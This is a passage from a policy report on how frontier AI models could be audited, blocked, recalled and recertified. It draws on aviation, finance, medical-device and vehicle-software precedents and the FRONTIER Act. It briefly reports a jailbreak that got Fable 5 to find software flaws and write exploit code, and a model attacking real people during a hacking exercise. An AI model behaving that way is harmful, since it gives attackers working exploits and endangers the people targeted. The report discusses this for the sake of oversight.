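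An insurer's losses are limited under any arrangement. An insurer with a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether the damage is $11 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has a strong financial reason to prevent a serious cyberattack but no additional one to prevent something a hundred times worse. For the largest risks, insurers have too little money at stake to replace a verifier that examines the danger directly.

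Insurance could still support verification. A developer may redact the public copy of its verifier's report, but an insurer can refuse to quote a price until it has read the full report.

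## Government inspectors and industry-funded bodies

A government can also audit AI companies itself, as it inspects nuclear plants. A law can let government inspectors enter a building without notice, demand documents, question staff and fine a company that refuses. Private evaluators usually have to negotiate for access, and a company can change its mind, as Anthropic did when it dropped one of METR's planned checks.

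Governments also know more about some threats. To find out whether a model would help an amateur make a nerve agent, a tester needs to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and some of that information is secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence. Officials could give private auditors security clearances, but each additional person with access could leak the information.

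A public auditor also has no client to lose, which matters more than who pays for the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a company that dislikes its inspectors can't hire different ones.

### When the state should do the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, covering aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity. It scores each regime using rough proxies. For example, it uses auditors' salaries to estimate how rare their skills are, and how the government would classify the evidence to estimate how sensitive it is.

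Public bodies did most of the auditing where the risks were severe and a few companies dominated the industry, as in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, which are far too numerous for officials to check individually. Mistakes in these areas also do less harm, and the evidence is less secret.

From this pattern, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is, which depends on how severe and uncertain the risk is, how hard the company's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the evidence is. Next it asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. It then chooses an auditor whose strengths match the answers.

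Suppose someone must test whether a developer's new frontier model could help a terrorist make a virus. This audit is critical because the possible harm is enormous, nobody knows how likely it is, the tester needs access to the model's internals, and a detailed report of a successful test might itself help a terrorist. The second step depends on the number of companies. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. Five companies would score at least 2,000, and Stein and colleagues already class nuclear cybersecurity as highly concentrated at 1,500. With so few companies to examine, a public body can cope even if it works slowly. At the third step, the audit should therefore go to a public body or to experts it appoints.

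The same procedure leads to a different answer for other checks on the same model. Compliance auditors in many industries already know how to determine whether a release committee followed its own rules, and the records would rarely help a terrorist. Stein and colleagues would leave this work to private auditors under public oversight, along with most security audits and standard tests that need only the public interface.

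By one estimate, a public body would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If five developers each release four frontier models a year, and the agency tests every model for five dangers, it must run 100 tests a year. If each test takes 12 people one month, the agency needs 100 full-time testers, plus staff to inspect companies' records and supervise private auditors.

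The comparison is better evidence of who usually audits than of who should. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the conditions in its industry, rather than measuring how well the nine regimes work. But credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies selling the securities, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. The distinction between critical and routine audits is still sensible, and it doesn't depend on the nine cases. Whether a public body should do the critical audits depends partly on whether a competent one exists.

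### The American and British institutes

The obvious candidate in the United States is the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. It was called CAISI until 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Several frontier developers agreed in spring 2026 to let it evaluate models before release, according to the *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. These agreements give the centre access only to the models of developers that choose to cooperate.

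The centre's budget is small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a tester costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for 33 of the 100 testers in the calculation above. A bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year, enough for 67. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also offered one to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both. Obernolte said that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed.

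The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That implies about $80 million a year, although the leading American developers are much larger than any in Britain. The institute also supplements civil service pay with an allowance for technical skills, which brought some advertised packages to £145,000 in 2025. Its work shows that a public body can recruit capable testers. It caught Claude Mythos 5 attacking real people during a hacking exercise, and published research on how models are becoming harder to monitor. But the British institute has no legal power to demand a model either, so a hostile developer could refuse it access.

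The American centre also has a political problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration replaced its first choice of director, Collin Burns, in April because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST, the institute that houses the centre, has been its acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

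In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. ABC News reported in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

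The second view has some merit, because a warning does little good if nobody with power reads it. A White House official told The Information that the centre had coordination problems with the Commerce Department. But the centre could send each report to the White House and the relevant committees of Congress on the same day, so the White House would get the findings quickly without managing the people who write them.

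A testing centre can lack capacity or independence, and fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. A centre with $100 million could discover that a popular model helps people make weapons and still say nothing because the White House wanted good news before a summit. A fully independent centre with 33 testers could publish whatever it liked, but it would have to admit in many of its reports that it hadn't had time to finish testing.

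Money and freedom to pay market salaries would fix the shortage of capacity. Congress could raise the money with a levy on the largest developers, as it does with nuclear plants. The centre's independence needs legal protection. A fixed term for the director would help, but it might not hold up, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has given presidents more freedom to dismiss agency heads. A duty to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days would probably be more durable, since anyone could see when the centre had missed a deadline. Britain's institute would benefit from such a rule too. It belongs to a government department and answers to ministers, so a new minister could end its openness.

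### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator short of staff can let a company's own employees do some of the regulator's checks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on that of the FAA, which relies heavily on this arrangement. Boeing pays about 1,500 employees to approve tests and designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw these employees had roughly 40 staff when the 737 MAX was being certified.

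The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and much of the work is routine, such as confirming that a new seat passes the same strength test as the old one. But the FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification as the project went on, and by late 2016 Boeing's employees were responsible for approving 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

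One new feature was software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change or did not grasp its importance. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA asked in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor would be a problem, but Boeing kept the design. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

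The employees who did the checking were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. An employee who delays a new aircraft may annoy the manager who decides on promotions, even if the employee is legally working for the government.

But the FAA itself made its worst decision, which was to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a repair. Its analysts estimated after that crash that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure. The second crash came three months after the estimate. Ending delegation would not have prevented the FAA's decision, because the agency already had the warning and the power to act.

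Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company that pressures them. Boeing still had some problems after the law passed. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place.

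An AI regulator with a small staff will be tempted to let developers' own testing teams certify their models. It could reasonably delegate tests with a fixed procedure and a clear score, and repeat a sample of them. It should itself assess anything new, such as a model's first access to the company's computer network, and decide how much risk is acceptable. It should also require developers to report changes, such as giving a model more powerful tools after describing it to the regulator. Boeing made a similar mistake when it expanded the power of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, without fully informing the Federal Aviation Administration.

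### A body like FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of auditor in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It would be a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and fines them. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

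The AI body would get most of its money from the industry, so it could pay for top researchers and the computing power for large tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would initially design its tests with the companies, but should eventually write its own secret ones. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough.

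The proposal won support quickly. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licensing regime, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei all want independent testing before release and a body that certifies compliance.

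The proposal's main advantage is that it could start quickly and pay well. It would also put any agreement to slow down under official supervision, which should worry antitrust lawyers less than a private deal among competitors. But FINRA's record gives reasons for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label dangerous brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it based its count on public records.

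Control by members would probably be a bigger danger in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a broker generally can't do business with the public without joining. If five AI companies split a $200 million budget equally, any one of them could leave during the voluntary phase and take $40 million with it. The companies could also delay the compulsory phase, because Hassabis doesn't specify who decides that the tests have proved effective. A board on which companies had many seats might keep finding that the tests needed more work. Congress should give that decision to a government official and set a date for the compulsory phase to begin unless the official publicly explains why it can't.

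Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that a majority of public members on the board may not be enough. FINRA already has such a majority, yet people still worry that its public members can acquire conflicts of interest and drift from the public's priorities. They propose instead that money from outside the industry pay for the standards, companies pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions do the evaluations. Companies would have to commit money and access to their models, including those used only internally, together for several years so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

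This separation is an improvement, because a company has less influence when it pays for computers than when it pays for the work of defining "safe". But it doesn't solve the problem of supervision. The SEC knows how brokers cheat their customers, but it has no particular skill in testing AI models, and a supervisor that can't tell a good test from a bad one will tend to accept what the body tells it. Even if the SEC supervised the body's finances and conflicts of interest, CAISI or a successor would need to repeat some of the body's tests, so an industry-funded body can add to the government's own testing capacity but can't replace it.

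Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the body would have early access to every leading company's models, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA has never had to protect anything comparable. A government laboratory would be a target too, but it usually has guards, secure buildings and experience keeping secrets.

### Comparing the auditors

The table compares five possible auditors, drawing partly on how Stein and colleagues describe their strengths and weaknesses.

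| Auditor | Skill | Independence | Access | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the model best | None | Complete | Fastest | Lowest |
| Auditor the developer hires | High, since it can pay well | Weak, because a harsh report may lose the client | What the contract allows | Weeks to months | From about $300,000 per audit |
| Auditor the state assigns | High, if enough auditors exist | Good, if someone repeats part of the work | What the law requires; secrets only with clearance | Slower, because each new team must learn the company | Similar fees, plus the re-checks |
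| Industry-funded body | Potentially very high | Depends on who controls the board and the money | Voluntary at first | Up to 30 days under Hassabis's plan | High, but companies pay most of it |
| State agency | Hard to build on government pay | Strong against companies, weaker against politicians | Potentially the widest, including intelligence | Slow to hire and to change its rules | About $30 million a year for 100 testers |

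No type of auditor is best in every respect, which is a good reason to combine them. The order in which a government adds them also matters. As soon as enough licensed private verifiers exist, the FRONTIER Act would have them judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with the government and adding private auditors later, if at all.

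Under ARI's approach, private auditors may eventually help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government may decide whether that framework meets federal standards. This is the right division, because deciding how much risk the public must accept is a political choice, and voters can't remove a private auditor.

Private auditors would take over the first question in three phases, separately for each kind of danger. In the first phase, government examiners do all the examinations. In the second, the government and one accredited private auditor, chosen by the developer, each examine the company. In the third, two private auditors do most of the examining, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. All fees go through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor may get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

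The third phase would also produce evidence about the auditors. If auditors chosen by developers passed 95 per cent of frameworks and assigned auditors passed 70 per cent of the same frameworks, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the chosen auditors were lenient. ARI wants marked differences like this to prompt a review, and an auditor that acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

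The government would keep doing some of the examinations in every phase so that its staff could still repeat a private auditor's work. The FAA's experience supports this rule, because an agency that hands over most of its checking may lose the ability to notice when it is done poorly. ARI also designed the plan to work even if no private market develops. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that the government must always be able to act when private auditors fail.

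Critics could fairly object that the first phase depends on a capable agency, which the United States doesn't have. ARI accepts that the examiners would need dedicated money and special hiring powers, perhaps borrowed from a national laboratory. Until they had both, the government could examine only the most dangerous abilities of the most capable models, and would have to leave the rest to assigned private auditors. That would depart from ARI's sequence, but it is better than waiting for a full staff before checking anyone.

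ARI's plan does less to keep politics out. ARI suggests having an official such as the Secretary of Commerce certify, against fixed criteria, that private auditors are ready to take over. A secretary who wanted a smaller agency, or a favour from the industry, might do so too early. Congress could require the Government Accountability Office to confirm the finding before private auditors take over any work.

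## Blocking a release, ordering corrections and recalling a system

An audit protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. Suppose an assessor finds that a new model, due for release in two weeks, helps with serious cyberattacks in 2 per cent of attempts. The government could publish the finding and let customers decide whether to use the model. It could order the developer to fix the safeguards, and fine it if it doesn't. It could also delay the release until the model passes a second test, or block the release altogether. If the model were already on the market, the government could order the developer to withdraw it.

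Publishing failed audits works best when the customers are the ones in danger. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its files, but a firm that uses a model to write advertisements loses nothing if the model also helps somebody attack a hospital. Few officials will ban a popular product over a moderate fault. If a law offered only publication and bans, many failed audits would probably have no consequence.

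### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of a catastrophe as the Act defines it. An order can stop training, internal use or release. It can also be narrower, such as by barring certain customers from access or forbidding any use without a specified safeguard.

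The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.

Suppose the developer receives the order on 1 March. It has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If both use all their time, the decision comes on 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, so the Secretary has five days left to replace it with a final order.

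A final order needs a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

The developer can't go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. It must then sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which has ten days to set a schedule. The order normally stays in force during the case. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so judges would ask whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, not whether they would have made the same choice.

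Putting the burden of proof on the government is fair, because a shutdown could cost a company billions of dollars. But the Secretary doesn't have to include a technical assessment until after publishing methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes no methods has less to prove. Congress should close this loophole by setting a deadline for publishing them. The deadlines for orders also require the agency to work fast. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so if the staff need 50 days to finish their work, the order lapses and the developer may turn the model back on.

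Anyone who violates an emergency order faces a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years. Breaching one of the Act's ordinary duties, such as the duty to publish a safety framework, carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A developer with yearly revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so a single ordinary fine would cost it 1 per cent of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted, and it might decide to pay. The emergency orders are hard to ignore because the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce them, and the court must do so if the developer has broken the order or is about to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes fines that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated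 violations. If the rate were 2 per cent, the same developer would owe $730 million, while one with revenue of $500 million would owe $10 million. Fines tied to revenue are a better way to deter companies of very different sizes.

### Ordering a specific repair

The emergency power doesn't help with a fault that is serious but not imminently catastrophic. If a verifier judges a developer's response to a recommended repair inadequate, the July text gives the government no clear power to order the repair. It does, however, require officials to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". The revision Trahan summarised in November 2026 adds a power to order specific corrections, which would fill this gap.

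A good corrective order would state the required result and the deadline but let the developer decide how to meet them. For the model that helps with 2 per cent of attacks, the order might require a rate below 0.1 per cent on a hidden set of tests within 21 days. An order to retrain a particular filter would be easier to enforce, but the developer could obey it without solving the problem. After the repair, the government could order extra assessments to check whether it had worked.

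### Tests that can block a release and tests that cannot

Under OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre could recommend repairs but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the centre's findings and explain how it responded. Federal agencies would refuse to use any frontier model that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would give developers with government customers a reason to cooperate.

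OpenAI wants the centre to build its expertise before taking on major new duties. This makes some sense because an inexperienced agency does less damage with a mistaken recommendation than with a mistaken ban. But a developer that disagreed with a correct warning could release the model anyway, and people outside the company might be harmed.

Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block a dangerous release or, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, reverse one that has already happened. Anthropic also accepts that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve, which brings its position closer to OpenAI's.

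Neither plan would work well if the agency were slow. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can test seven. Under OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline lets the release go ahead, so 13 models a year would come out without a finished evaluation. The agency's power to block releases under Anthropic's plan could work in two ways. If every model had to wait for approval, 13 more would join the queue each year, and officials would face great pressure to approve them untested. If the agency could block a model only after finding a danger, the 13 untested models would come out, as under OpenAI's plan.

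If the agency misses its deadline, the developer should be free to release a model that is no more dangerous than ones the agency has already tested. But if the developer's own tests show that the model has crossed a new danger threshold, the agency should get one extension of perhaps 30 days. A named official should then have to approve or block the release and send Congress the reasons.

### The Fable 5 directive

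In June 2026 the US government halted access to a frontier model, although it had no certification law. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted security organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

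According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

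The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used a type of letter that requires a single company, without public notice, to get a licence for certain exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries but restricted foreigners from every country. Using a hosted model may not involve an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights. Commerce would probably reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

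Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange. These included giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and telling it quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also rejected harmless coding requests more often.

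Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of the directive: a government facing a possible leak of dangerous abilities should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. That is reasonable in an emergency, but someone independent must then settle those questions, and the directive set up no hearing for that. The evidence that the flaws were minor comes mostly from Anthropic. The ban on foreigners was also a poor match for the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

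Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have needed to show a material risk of catastrophe, and a few minor flaws would hardly have been enough. Anthropic's argument about rival models might have counted for less, because the Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". This is sensible because otherwise the makers of two equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model as an excuse.

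The government didn't follow the episode with clear public rules. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models. Conner calls the review "de facto" licensing. Developers are officially allowed to decline it, but after June they have reason to wonder what would happen if they did.

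### Recalling hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because customers used copies on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. No car maker can recall its products that quickly. Recalling a hosted model is difficult mainly because businesses depend on it. A hospital's scheduling program, for example, may fail when the model is withdrawn. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so its customers could switch to them. A certifier should require developers to keep an earlier approved model ready as a replacement.

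Published weights can't be effectively recalled. If 20,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them delete it, 200 people still have copies and can make more. Those 200 probably include the people most likely to misuse it.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about model weights that people have already downloaded. An emergency order covers modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights before the order and runs them alone could ignore it. The government could still stop the developer from offering further downloads, which would slow the spread a little.

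Checks before publishing a model's weights therefore need to be stricter than checks before a hosted release. If a fault causes $2 million of damage a day and the developer of a hosted model stops it after 30 days, the damage totals $60 million. If the weights are public and people keep using them for three years, the damage is about $2.2 billion. The assessor should also test the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. A developer could host a model for six months before publishing the weights, so that many faults would appear while a recall was still possible. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copy, and would make little sense if equally capable weights were already public.

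The emergency power is poorly suited to stopping the publication of weights, because the Secretary must find that the danger is present or impending. The Secretary can stop publication only before it happens, when the first attack may be a year away. Congress should let the Secretary treat the publication of weights as an imminent danger if it would create a catastrophic risk that nobody could undo.

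### Protection against political misuse

A government that can switch off a company's main product can use that power to punish the company. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in 2026, and the Cato Institute notes that a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government in that dispute. When Commerce stopped Fable 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the directive was retaliation, since Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to worry. But without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell whether officials were acting on that worry or punishing the company.

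The FRONTIER Act would make misuse harder by requiring the Secretary to publish final orders, with some redactions, and to send every order to Congress within three days. It would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could get around that clause by giving a different reason. When Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and a future Secretary could cite the same risks to issue another such letter. The clause should cover any order that takes a model away from the general public for reasons of safety or security. Congress should also avoid giving another department its own power to order shutdowns, as a bill described in Law360's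 *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would do for Homeland Security.

The Secretary would still have a lot of freedom. The Secretary can pick the hearing officer and may ignore the advice of the Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would have the technical knowledge. The Act doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, and 45 days without court review could be long enough for a rival to take many of the company's customers. Congress could require the Secretary to publish the Under Secretary's advice, and let a court review an order issued without notice once ten days have passed. It could also require the Secretary to run the same test on comparable models and apply the same treatment to any that fail, which would make it much harder to single out one company.

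A Secretary might also show favouritism by ignoring a verifier's warning about a model whose maker is friendly with the White House. The Act's hearings and court review protect only developers that the government has stopped. The Secretary should have to answer each urgent referral within a few days and send Congress the reasons for any decision not to act.

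## Certifying upgrades

Every repair or improvement to a model creates a new version that nobody has certified. An AI company may change a product every week by rewording its instructions, connecting a new tool or training the model further. At that pace, a version that takes six weeks to assess will be about six versions out of date when it is certified.

Requiring a new certificate for every change would make some products more dangerous. Suppose attackers are using a flaw in a program to break into 20 companies a day. The developer has a fix, but it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a new fault that harms 500 companies before anyone notices. Releasing the fix today would harm ten companies on average, while waiting 30 days for approval would allow 600 break-ins. But if developers could make any change without a new certificate, the original certificate would be weak evidence that the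 product still met the standard after its first update.

### Patched products in Common Criteria

Security certifiers have struggled for years with products that change after certification. Common Criteria is an international standard that governments use to certify the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A certificate covers only the versions and configurations that the evaluators examined. The CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?* explains that a certificate for version 1.0 does not apply to version 1.0.1. If an update fixes a known flaw, a government office that may use only certified products has to either break its own rule by installing the update or keep running the flawed version.

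CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets minimum rules for such changes in countries that recognise one another's certificates. The developer writes an impact analysis describing each change and its effect on security. According to Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024), the certifier can extend the certificate if the changes have not weakened the case for trusting the product. Otherwise an independent evaluator has to do new work, reusing earlier results where possible. In March 2025, for example, the American scheme used CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) to extend a product's certificate from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. A product that changed every week would need 52 such reports a year.

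Impact analysis is also harder for AI. A programmer who changes three lines of code can usually work out which functions depend on them. Further training can change billions of weights at once, so the developer can't trace the effects in the same way.

Japan's scheme also covers products that haven't changed when attackers have learned new methods. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity* calls evaluating such a product again a re-assessment. AI certifiers will need re-assessments too, because somebody may discover a new jailbreak soon after a model passes its tests.

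### Approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some future changes to a device when it approves the device itself. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing those changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

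The plan for a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the company to retrain it on new scans if the new version finds at least 92 per cent of strokes overall, and 90 per cent in every age group, in scans that weren't used in training. If a version scores 93 per cent overall and at least 91 per cent in each group, the company can send it straight to hospitals. If a version scores 94 per cent overall but only 85 per cent for patients over 80, the company can't release it under the plan.

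A plan can also cover new inputs, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine, or better performance for a particular group of patients. But the device must keep its intended use, so the company couldn't use the plan to turn its stroke detector into a tumour detector. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests limiting how far those updates may go. A company that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

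The American rules also help to prevent gradual decline. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version the FDA cleared before those changes. An AI certifier should likewise compare every update with the version it last assessed in full, which would expose a decline much sooner than comparing each update with the one before. If each update may fail 10 per cent more often than the last, a failure rate of one in 1,000 could grow to about one in 150 after 20 updates (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

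Advance approval suits products with one job, because the company can say what it will change and how it will measure the result. It suits general-purpose models less well. Training a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers, which a plan to improve its coding would not have listed.

### Certifying the way a company updates

For cars, the UN (2021) instead requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its system of managing software updates before the authorities will approve a type of vehicle. This rule, Regulation 156, came from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). RDW's *Software updates* describes how it works in the Netherlands, where the vehicle authority or a body it designates audits the system. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer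 stops meeting the requirements. It must also test a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer does what its documents describe.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to be able to identify every software version, with a hash or similar check, and find out which other systems an update might affect. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, the test results and whether it sought approval. It must also consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether changes to the vehicle's functions affect the approval. An update to the music player can usually go straight to drivers, while one that lengthens the braking distance has to go to the approval authority first.

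AI companies, too, would do well to ask routinely whether their old test results still apply. The results usually still apply after a change to the help page, but after retraining, the company should assume they don't until it has repeated the tests.

A vehicle keeps its approval when the manufacturer's update certificate expires. This is fair, because drivers shouldn't lose the use of their cars over the manufacturer's paperwork. UN experts were still discussing the continued validity of approvals in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. For AI, an expired certificate should stop ordinary upgrades but not security repairs.

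Common Criteria is moving in a similar direction. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 9569:2023* describes a standard for assessing how a vendor makes and distributes patches, so that certifiers can handle patched products faster. This saves a lot of time, but a company can follow a good procedure and still release a faulty update if it never tests for that fault.

### What counts as a substantial modification

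Lawmakers have mostly tried to separate large changes from small ones. The EU's AI Act treats a change to a high-risk system as substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act and the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment. After a substantial change, the maker must repeat the assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the maker specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA's rule is similar.

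The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models use computing power to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The usual threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company could remove the model's safeguards with less than a ten-thousandth of that amount, so the threshold is a poor measure of danger.

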